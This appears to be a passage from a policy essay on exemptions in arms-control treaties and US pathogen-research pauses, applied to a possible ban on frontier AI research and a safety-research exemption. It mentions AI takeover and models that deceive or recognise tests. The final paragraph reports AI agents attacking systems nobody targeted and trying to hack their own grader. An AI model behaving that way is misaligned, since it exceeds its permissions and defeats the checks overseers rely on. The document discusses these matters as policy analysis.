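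Opponents of exemptions can say that Article VIII undermined the moratorium for three decades. Supporters can reply that it kept Japan inside the Commission, where it had to publish its plans and could be sued, and that Japan left once the exemption became harder to use. Both arguments are plausible. Negotiators of a ban on AI research would also have to decide whether to grant an exemption if a powerful country refused to join without one.

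### Vaccines, defence and the Soviet weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows work with biological agents if its purpose is peaceful. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, members undertake never to develop, produce or keep biological agents unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" can justify the kinds and amounts involved. The exception is hard to avoid, because people need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines and test protective masks. But the convention does not specify how much anthrax is too much, and it has no inspectors to check how much a country holds.

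Britain had proposed a stricter draft that would have banned research and provided for on-site inspections (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its weapons programme. A secret decree ordered the military development of modern biotechnology and created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Another decree, in 1974, promoted the same science for medicine, agriculture and industry, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities. By 1990, it had tested 13 agents for use as weapons.

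The Soviet government had decided to break the convention before it took effect, so the peaceful-purposes clause did not cause the violation. But the clause made the violation easier to hide, because a laboratory with large stocks of plague bacteria could be doing legitimate work. Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after the director of one of its laboratories defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times in little over a year to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, and Russia admitted it only in 1992.

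Later events suggest that inspection can help outsiders judge whether a site has given up weapons work. Western aid programmes helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and the accompanying visits satisfied outsiders that the conversion was real. Russia also agreed to open its military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he concluded that nobody outside could know whether they were still working on weapons.

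Without inspection, a country that complies with a ban can't prove it. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. Soviet officials toured one of its former weapons centres in 1972, but their health minister complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that American work was continuing in secret, and Zilinskas thinks this distrust helped shape the decision to expand the Soviet programme. American agencies had encouraged the distrust by using a double agent to send false messages that the US programme was still running. Leitenberg doubts that the messages influenced Soviet policy.

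A government with an exempt AI laboratory could have the same trouble convincing a rival that the laboratory only does safety research. If the rival suspects a secret weapons project, it may start one itself.

### How much nerve agent may a country keep?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also has a purpose test. According to the text published by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

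However, the convention also sets measurable limits for the most dangerous chemicals. Schedule 1 lists these chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, which have few peaceful uses. The limits below come from the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Where the chemicals are | Maximum amount | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
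| A whole country | 1 tonne at any time; 1 tonne acquired in any year | Declarations to the OPCW |
| Its single small-scale production facility | Within the national tonne; no reaction vessel above 100 litres, and 500 litres for all vessels larger than 5 litres | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
| One further facility for protective work | 10 kg produced a year | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
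| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities | 10 kg produced a year each | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
| Small research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories | Less than 100 g produced a year each | No declaration or inspection under these rules |

Suppose a country wants to make sarin to test gas masks. At least 180 days before a new small-scale facility opens, the government must declare the facility's exact location and provide an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. Every year, it must report how much sarin the facility made, used and stored, and how much it expects to make the following year. If the country wants to send sarin to another member, both must give 30 days' notice, and the recipient can't pass it on to a third country.

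Inspectors don't have to decide whether the scientists really want the sarin for testing gas masks, because they can measure how much there is. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted any. The court did something similar with JARPA II, but inspectors check while the work is going on, and the treaty sets the limits rather than the government that wants the exemption.

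The limits on reaction vessels matter as much as the limits on stocks. The Soviet Union kept at least seven or eight plants ready to start producing biological agents, and together they could have made thousands of tons within a year of an order. A limit on stocks alone would not have covered these plants. A chemical facility with 500 litres of vessels and no equipment set up for continuous production is much less useful for preparing for war.

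The negotiators also tried not to burden harmless work. A hospital laboratory that makes a few grams of a restricted chemical for research does not need to be inspected. Members that transfer up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes can give notice at the time of the transfer instead of 30 days before.

A fixed list can go out of date. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), members first added chemicals to the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. The additions included the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned people in the English city of Salisbury the year before. Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the convention's purpose test applies to any toxic chemical, whether or not it is listed. But the one-tonne limit and its inspections did not yet apply, and the purpose test alone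 provided no easy way to check who was making the agents.

The convention has a fairly good record, with serious exceptions. By 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared. Yet international investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin and chlorine after the country joined in 2013. Inspections of declared sites could not find everything Syria had hidden, and chlorine is not on any of the schedules because industry uses so much of it.

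### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release underground gas. The American effort, Project Plowshare, ran from 1957 to 1975, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, counts 35 such explosions in the American programme and 124 in the Soviet one.

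Article V of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised that countries without nuclear weapons would share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but the nuclear powers would supply and control the devices. Other members could not build a nuclear explosive for any purpose. India refused to sign and complained that the treaty did not distinguish military from peaceful explosions, according to the Nuclear Museum.

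India had agreements with Canada, which had supplied its CIRUS research reactor, and with the United States, which had supplied heavy water to run it. Both required India to use the technology for peaceful purposes. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) show that the US State Department warned India in October 1970 that a peaceful explosion was indistinguishable from a weapons test and would violate their agreements. In early 1972, the department's analysts predicted that India would claim otherwise. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

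Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union took its place. India made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s, so it may not have been planning an arsenal when it set off the device. Raja Ramanna, who had helped direct the work, told an Indian news agency in 1997 that the test "was not all that peaceful", as quoted in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program*. He added that "a gun is a gun", whether one shoots at a person or at the ground. Whatever India intended at the time, it had shown that it could build a bomb.

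The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem. In 1974, they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, but either country could have evaded the limit by describing a larger test as an engineering project. Their 1976 treaty on peaceful explosions therefore applied the same limit to any single explosion, so relabeling a test would not allow a larger one. The treaty also required observers for some groups of explosions with a larger combined yield.

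The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 dropped the allowance. It prohibits nuclear explosions whether they are "weapons-related or peaceful", in the words of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Members could still permit peaceful explosions, but only if a review conference agreed by consensus. This makes monitoring simpler, because monitors need to establish only that a nuclear explosion happened.

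A ban that applies regardless of purpose still has to define what it prohibits and get states to join. The test ban treaty does not define "explosion" in technical terms, which leaves room for disputes about very small tests. It also can't take effect until all 44 listed states have ratified it. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States, Russia and China still refuse to ratify, and that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which they deny. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), from an international movement of doctors against nuclear weapons, maintains that all the states that signed have complied. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and all three have tested nuclear weapons since 1996.

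### Purposes, quantities and places

The table compares the allowances in the four cases with the test ban that has none.

| Agreement | Permitted purpose | Measurable limit | Outside checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling convention | Scientific research | A catch that the whaling country sets itself | Advisory committee, then a court | More than 10,000 minke whales killed before the court ruled |
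| Biological Weapons Convention | Prophylactic, protective or other peaceful work | None | None | A large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection | 1 tonne per country, with lower limits for most facilities | Routine inspections and instruments | Declared stockpiles destroyed, but some members cheated |
| Nuclear supply agreements with India | Peaceful use | None on explosions | Weak safeguards | The 1974 test |
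| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | None | No explosions at all | Worldwide monitoring network | Little testing, but the treaty is not in force |

Exemptions based on purpose worked poorly when the country that wanted the exemption also judged its own purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention worked better because it tied the purpose to quantity limits, declared sites and inspections. Numerical limits are not enough if the country sets them itself, as Japan did with the catch targets for JARPA II, its Antarctic whaling research program.

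Inspections may not fully explain the difference. By the 1990s, the major powers had less use for chemical weapons and were willing to destroy them. The Soviet military, however, wanted its biological weapons in 1972 and would probably have tried to deceive inspectors too. Even so, the Russian sites that outsiders could visit ended up under much less suspicion than those they could not, although both came from the same programme.

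### Why AI is harder

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines limits on training with monitored facilities, much as the chemical convention combines limits on quantity with monitored facilities. But limiting quantity reduces the danger from chemicals more than it can for software. Soviet chemical arsenals held thousands of tonnes, so a country with only one tonne of nerve agent has far less than a large war would use. A model is a file, so a thief who takes one copy from an exempt laboratory has the whole model and can make more copies.

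In this respect, AI is closer to biology, where a small sample can grow into a large stock. A thief with a vial of anthrax still needs fermenters and the skill to use them, while someone with a stolen model needs only enough chips to run it, usually far fewer than were needed to train it.

Copying also makes theft harder to notice. If a facility makes 10 kilograms of sarin and its records account for 9, inspectors know that a kilogram is missing. When somebody copies a model, the original stays where it was, so checking what is inside the building would not reveal the theft. Inspectors would have to monitor every connection out of the building.

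The effect of a given limit also changes much faster for AI than for chemicals. A gram of sarin is as poisonous as it was in 1997, but Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls about sixfold a year. If an AI treaty took 22 years to first revise its limits, as the chemical convention did with its schedules, the limits would be meaningless long before then.

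The most serious difference is that the permitted and forbidden products may be the same object. With nerve agents, the amount usually separates research from war, since 100 grams is plenty for a laboratory and almost useless to an army. But a single powerful model is enough for either the deception study or a commercial product. The nearest equivalents in the treaty record are India's nuclear device and whale meat, which is the same product whether the whale was killed for science or for sale, and the exemption did not work well in either case.

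An inspector who can't tell a model's purpose by examining it can still check where it is and how people use it. The whaling convention let researchers sell the meat, which gave them a reason to catch more whales than their research needed. An AI exemption could forbid a laboratory from selling access to its model or using it for anything except the approved experiments. The laboratory would then have less reason to invent a scientific purpose, though its staff would still learn how to build the model.

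## What happened when risky pathogen research was paused with exceptions?

Treaties bind governments, which then decide what their own scientists may do. An AI regulator would have to judge individual projects, and the closest precedent for that is American policy on *gain-of-function research*. This research gives a virus or another microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. Scientists hope to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic and how to prepare for them, but an altered microbe could escape from the laboratory and start one.

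The US government has twice stopped funding risky pathogen research, in 2014 with an exception for urgent projects and in 2025 with no exceptions that scientists could apply for. It controls this research mainly through funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no general federal law enforces laboratory safety with penalties, although one programme controls who may hold certain dangerous agents. Federal rules mostly do not cover privately funded research, so a scientist with a private sponsor could have continued during either pause. Private companies pay for most of the largest AI models, so a ban that worked only through grants would hardly affect them. The pauses are therefore more useful as evidence of how officials sort dangerous projects from safe ones than as a model for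 enforcing an AI ban.

### The pause of October 2014

In 2012, after two groups' experiments with H5N1 bird flu alarmed many of their colleagues, influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary moratorium that lasted about a year. The government's later pause went further, stopping federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, as The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reported. The Verge Today's *White house halts research into super strains of infectious diseases* (2014) quotes Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as saying that such studies inform "public health and preparedness efforts" but carry risks that "need to be understood better".

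The pause applied to projects that officials could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Most work on natural strains could continue. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

NIH stopped 21 projects and, over the next three years, allowed ten of them to resume, five on influenza and five on MERS. MERS had killed about a third of the people known to have caught it. Researchers needed a laboratory animal that could catch it before they could test drugs and vaccines, and the pause stopped the work to develop one. NIH began allowing these projects to resume within about two months.

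Some of the researchers thought the pause covered their work by mistake, because a virus that has adapted to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people. If they were right, NIH was using the exception to correct an overly broad definition. The exception suited MERS research, which was urgent because the disease was new and deadly. But harmless work isn't always urgent, so urgency is the wrong test for work that a rule covers by accident. In the AI example, the drug company's model might never pass such a test, however safe it was.

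Critics complain more about a project that never needed an exception. In mid-2016, an NIH committee considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China and let the work proceed. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes an informal review in which members discussed their concerns but relied on assumptions instead of checking further. NIH officials have maintained that the work fell outside their definition of gain-of-function research. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, counts it as gain-of-function research that NIH kept funding during the pause.

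This dispute is about who decides what a ban covers, not about where COVID-19 came from, which scientists have not settled. The head of an agency could grant an exception only after finding that the work was urgently necessary, but a committee of NIH scientists could decide that a project needed no exception just by reading the definition narrowly. An AI ban with a very strict exemption could have the same weakness if junior officials can declare a project outside the ban.

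### Why NIH started funding the work again

Scientists argued throughout the pause about whether the research was worth its risks. The Verge Today (2017) describes a 2015 exchange in which several virologists wrote that changing a virus's genes is the only way to be certain what those genes do. That knowledge helps explain how viruses become resistant to drugs or begin to infect new hosts. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that creating new, more dangerous viruses brings "a unique risk that a laboratory accident could spark a pandemic killing millions".

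In December 2017, the government ended the pause and replaced it with case-by-case review. If a funder such as NIH thought proposed research might create or use an enhanced virus capable of causing a pandemic, it had to refer the proposal to a panel in its parent department, Health and Human Services. Vaccine production and surveillance of natural viruses did not count as enhancement, so neither needed referral.

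The panel applied eight criteria. Independent experts had to find the science sound, and the virus had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer method that would work equally well. The laboratory had to be capable of doing the work safely, the researchers had to be able to share the results responsibly, the funding had to allow continued oversight, and the project had to be ethically justifiable.

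These are good criteria. The third is a version of the net-effect test, although it counts medical benefits as well as reductions in risk, and the fourth is a comparative test with a sensible baseline. But the panel rarely got to use them. According to Britschgi, it reviewed only a handful of experiments, let almost all of them proceed unchanged, and never saw the Wuhan experiments.

The small number of reviews could mean that dangerous proposals were rare, or that funders failed to refer them. Funders have some reason not to refer a project, because they have already judged the science worth funding and a referral brings delay and unwelcome attention. If funders refer only one in five dangerous projects, the review panel can stop at most a fifth of them, even if it never makes a mistake.

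Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because the department did not publish the panel's membership or its reasoning. In 2019, journalists discovered that the panel had approved two influenza projects the year before. Lipsitch and other critics objected that the government was funding research that could endanger the public without explaining why. Wolinetz (2024) defended the system, telling a Senate committee that American oversight of pathogen research was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. That may well be true, but the panel could have been stricter than any foreign equivalent and still have missed most of the dangerous work.

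### The policy that expired before it began

After the COVID-19 pandemic, the government's biosecurity advisers proposed much broader reviews. In 2023, virologists warned that this plan would stop critical research, including work on vaccines, as Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* recounts. The policy that followed in May 2024 required special reviews for more studies than before but was narrower than the advisers' proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

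Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the new policy an A minus. He thought it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Britschgi also criticizes the policy for still letting funders decide which experiments get the tougher review.

Nobody found out how well the policy would work. Universities spent a year preparing for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days.

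### Forty projects and no exceptions

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. The 2014 pause had named three kinds of virus, but the 2025 order's definition could apply to any infectious agent or toxin. It covered research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that sought or achieved at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment.

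The order seems to have allowed for exceptions, since it required agencies to report any they made to the White House science office for review. But NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025), a notice dated 18 June, said that NIH would not accept requests for exceptions for projects that met the definition. The notice also gave researchers until the end of the month to find and report any such work that NIH had missed.

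In July, NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and is usually curable with antibiotics. NIH had flagged twelve of these under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment. Most of the tuberculosis studies investigated how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some were trying to weaken it. The American Society for Microbiology complained in a letter written for 40 organisations (*ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*, 2025) that NIH had stopped experiments that had been standard in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years.

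OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* gives NIH's explanation that staff at the agency's infectious disease institute listed projects that might meet the definition, then "inappropriately" removed those they judged did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that this added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had considered safe.

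People who wanted stricter rules disliked the list too. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that it left out dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses. He accused the officials in charge of virology grants of defying the order by not reporting them. His accusation is hard to check, but the list included almost no virology projects, even though viruses had been the main worry for more than a decade.

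NIH therefore seems to have stopped some research it didn't need to stop while letting some dangerous projects continue. Even a broad definition can miss dangerous projects if the people who apply it disagree with it or with one another. Overruling the staff made the list longer, but apparently by adding more studies of a treatable bacterium.

An AI ban could make the same mistake if it listed forbidden outcomes. Suppose a law prohibited research that helps models evade detection. It would immediately cover a team that builds detectors, because the team has to study how models evade them, just as the tuberculosis researchers had to study how the bacterium resists drugs. But a company that trained a more capable commercial model might report nothing, because it wasn't trying to make the model deceptive.

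### Does the 2026 policy contain an exemption?

The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. NIH announced it on 28 July. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), the NIH director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides gain-of-function research into two classes. The government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, which now includes work with "a substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes as well as work that seeks or achieves one. It can fund "potential" gain-of-function research, but only after an independent body reviews the project and confirms that it is not in the prohibited class. Researchers must submit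 a plan for reducing the risk, and the policy specifies that this is not a plan for doing the dangerous work safely.

The policy has no formal exemption for the prohibited class, but under a footnote to the definition, reviewers are to weigh a project's possible contribution to medical treatments and vaccines against the harm it could do. By its terms, the policy also does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. A reviewer who thinks a vaccine project is dangerous but valuable can therefore conclude that it is not "dangerous gain-of-function research". This could let useful work continue, as an exemption would, without anyone having to state openly that the government was permitting something dangerous.

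Agency heads can also ask for a review within 30 days, instead of the usual target of 90, if the benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. These grounds resemble the 2014 exception, but they only speed up the review. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the drafts until August 2025, told Britschgi that officials had fought over whether parts of the government could "bypass the whole process on national security grounds". The published policy does not allow this. However, the review body can leave sensitive information out of its annual public reports, so outsiders may learn little about the projects given faster reviews.

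The policy deals with the referral problem more directly. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might be covered, their institutions must certify the answer, and the funder must check it. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not covered. Anyone who makes a false statement may lose current funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Bhattacharya wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funders would no longer mark their own homework, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. But the review body only makes recommendations, and funders will still make the final decision.

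### What scientists fear from it

Heavy penalties make researchers less likely to hide dangerous work, but they may also scare them away from safe work. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology worries that scientists will avoid valuable studies because the consequences of a mistake are so severe. He says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that detects, prevents and treats illness. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall points out that researchers do experiments because they often can't predict the results.

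Under the policy, a scientist who unexpectedly gets a result that may meet the definition must stop work at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. That is reasonable, except that the penalties also apply to scientists who fail to recognise such a result. AI developers would face this problem more often, because a model can acquire abilities during training that nobody expected. If the law punishes developers for noticing these abilities too late, they have a reason not to look very hard for them.

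Lipsitch has wanted tighter controls for years, but he doubts that this policy will reliably provide them. He says its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Much depends on how reviewers interpret a few phrases. A project has "potential" if experts would expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy does not give a number, so one reviewer may take this to mean one chance in ten and another one in a thousand.

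NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said the suspended projects would stay paused until the agency had issued its own detailed requirements. The government also had to set up the review body by October 2026, and the guidance was due in November. Even if officials met both deadlines, the projects would have been stopped for about sixteen months before anyone could review them under the new rules. 虎嗅网 adds that NIH had paused at least several more projects, and that some of those it stopped studied the antibodies people make against viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

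### Who decided, and how long it took

The table shows who sorted the projects under each policy and how a covered project could continue.

| Policy | Who first judged whether a project was covered | How a covered project could continue | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | NIH | An exception for urgent work | NIH released 10 of 21 projects |
| 2017 framework | The funder | Approval after a department panel's review | The panel reviewed a handful and let almost all proceed |
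| 2024 policy | Researchers and institutions, then the funder | Approval after a department review | It never took effect, because the White House ordered a revision or replacement the day before it was due to start |
| 2025 suspension | NIH staff, whom its leadership overruled | NIH accepted no requests for exceptions | NIH stopped about 40 projects, around half of them on tuberculosis |
| 2026 policy | Researchers and institutions, then the funder | Not at all, but doubtful cases go to an independent body | The body was due in October 2026 |

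Under every policy that took effect, deciding what the rule covered mattered at least as much as deciding on exceptions. Both sides' strongest complaints are about coverage. Tuberculosis researchers say officials stopped work that was never dangerous, and critics say officials let the Wuhan experiments and many virus projects avoid scrutiny altogether. A ban on AI research would probably produce the same complaints if it set demanding standards for exemptions but let each agency or company decide whether it needed one.

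Publicity made the mistakes easier to find. Once journalists and campaigners had the details of the 2025 suspensions, tuberculosis researchers could point to harmless projects that NIH had stopped, and Ebright could point to dangerous ones it had missed. Outsiders could not do this for the 2017 panel's decisions. An AI regulator could not publish everything, because some details would help people break the ban, but it could usually publish a project's general aim, the decision and the reasons for it.

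The two pauses also differed in when scientists could ask to continue. In 2014, the exception existed from the first day, so NIH could release the MERS work within months even though the pause lasted more than three years. In 2025, NIH stopped the projects first, and the final decision had to wait for a policy that had not been written yet. A sixteen-month delay is a benefit when a project really could start a pandemic, but it holds back harmless work without making anyone safer. The American Society for Microbiology warned that such suspensions could drive researchers out of the field.

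Delay could harm AI safety research even more, because AI changes faster. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about elevenfold in sixteen months. A ban would slow this decline, but if it did so only partly, a laboratory could apply to study the most worrying models of the day and get its answer after newer models had become the main concern.

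## Should safety research on powerful models be exempt?

Delay does the most harm to safety research that depends on the newest and most capable models. If most safety research does, a ban that keeps researchers away from those models also stops most of the work on making AI safe. But the same models help people build even more capable ones, so an exemption for safety research could undermine the ban.

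### Can researchers make progress with weaker models?

Since 2023, some opponents of a pause have argued that it would damage the safety research it is supposed to help. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they test it and fix what goes wrong. If a law limits alignment researchers to models they can already align fairly well, they have little left to fix, and they can't find out whether their methods work on stronger models. These critics point to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose language model to experiment on. Most of them wrote theory or ran toy experiments, and in the critics' view little of that work has helped with the models people use today.

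The same critics argue that alignment and capability research can hardly be separated. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want, and it also turned erratic text predictors into useful products. A regulator who had exempted it as safety research would have allowed one of the main advances behind ChatGPT.

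The first argument, that alignment research needs strong models, supports exempting it from a ban. The second, that it can't be separated from capability research, counts against an exemption because capability research could continue under it. The critics conclude that there should be no ban, but a supporter of the ban could accept the second argument and conclude that there should be no exemption. The second argument is overstated, though. Ren and colleagues found that scores on only around half of the safety benchmarks they examined rose strongly with capability, so the overlap is large but not complete.

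The first argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), agrees that a pause made little sense then, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares aligning them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers would still have plenty to study under a ban that froze AI at its present level and let them keep the existing models.

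### How long will the ban last?

Carlsmith considers alignment research on real AI systems the key goal of holding back capabilities, mainly because he doubts that governments could hold them back for decades. Many groups could build dangerous AI, a new government may pull out of an agreement, and it is hard to verify that a rival has stopped working on algorithms. He thinks a few years is more realistic. After that, somebody will resume building more advanced AI, and it will be no safer than before unless people have used the time to learn how to control it. Because time would be short, he wants AI systems to do much of the research.

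Carlsmith also describes people who would refuse the exemption. Some expect alignment research on anything like current AI to add almost no protection, so they think even slight spillover would make the exemption harmful on net. Others fear the research will lead to capability breakthroughs. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book he cites, would use the time during a ban to make people more intelligent, because they think even today's geniuses aren't clever enough to solve the alignment problem.

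Carlsmith expects safety research by enhanced humans to take well over a decade if it depends on changing biological brains. Scientists would have to develop the enhancement, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Brain emulation might be quicker with a lot of help from AI, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. The enhanced researchers might also eventually need to experiment on real AI systems, in which case the regulator would face the same application years later.

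The dispute is therefore partly about how long a ban can last. There is time to wait for better researchers if the ban lasts thirty years but not if it lasts three, though a longer ban also gives methods more time to leak from exempt laboratories. Scher and colleagues, who reject automated alignment research, designed their treaty to hold for decades if necessary. But exemptions can themselves shorten a ban. If exempt research leaks and makes dangerous models cheaper to build, a ban that could have lasted ten years may fail after five.

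### The same AI can do both kinds of research

An AI system that does alignment research reads papers, proposes changes to how a model is trained, writes the code, runs the experiments and interprets the results. Capability research requires the same skills. Carlsmith's preferred safety tool, an AI that does alignment research, is therefore likely to be able to do capability research too. Forethought would restrict that ability first, and it is the first item on Sanders and Casar's list of forbidden traits.

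AI is already speeding up capability research. METR concluded this about Anthropic, and Amodei considers AI the main cause of what he calls a drastic acceleration across the industry since about the summer. The evidence for automated alignment research is weaker. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI systems made progress on alignment problems, but people had already identified those problems and knew how to test for them.

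AI may continue to help capability research more than alignment research, because an AI system that can run thousands of experiments is most useful when each one gives a clear result. A capability researcher can often tell that an idea has worked because the model's scores go up. But when a model behaves well in every test, an alignment researcher still has to work out whether it is aligned or has just recognised the tests.

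A law could therefore allow such a model to exist but restrict how people use it. A California bill introduced in December 2026, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would do this. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a set period after finishing a new model, these developers could test it, sell access to it, train it further and use it for safety and security work, but they could not use it to automate their AI research.

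This safety exemption within a temporary restriction depends on a purpose test. Suppose a company tells its new model to find a way of making other models more honest, and the model discovers a training method that needs half as much data. The company has obeyed the rule, but its engineers now know the method and can use it in their next commercial model. The purpose test doesn't prevent this spillover because it controls only what the researchers set out to do.

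### Counting safety research

To enforce a rule of this kind, an inspector has to know what a company is using its chips for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that nearly every way of slowing AI down depends on such audits, because a company with enough unmonitored compute can break almost any rule.

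In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) propose using these reports to cap capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute. The company could use the rest to serve customers and do other research, including safety research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They don't think this would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

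Dean and Larsen's proposal includes an example report in which a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and only 4 percent for other research. The company could appear to double its other research by relabelling a sixteenth of its capability research. A cap on capability research makes relabelling more tempting, because every project that counts as safety research leaves more room under the cap. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra measures, even if companies tried to deceive them. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a cap of 15 percent could be using 21 percent for capability research, two-fifths more than the law allows.

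These audits would work best for research that uses a lot of compute for one obvious purpose. Auditors can check that a company is running a program to search for deception in an existing model. They would find it much harder to classify a training run that aims to make a model both more honest and better at following complicated instructions.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei proposes *pacing* rather than a ban: improving AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His September essay sets out three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access their own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability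 could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

An incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The incident did little damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned group could take over much of the internet.

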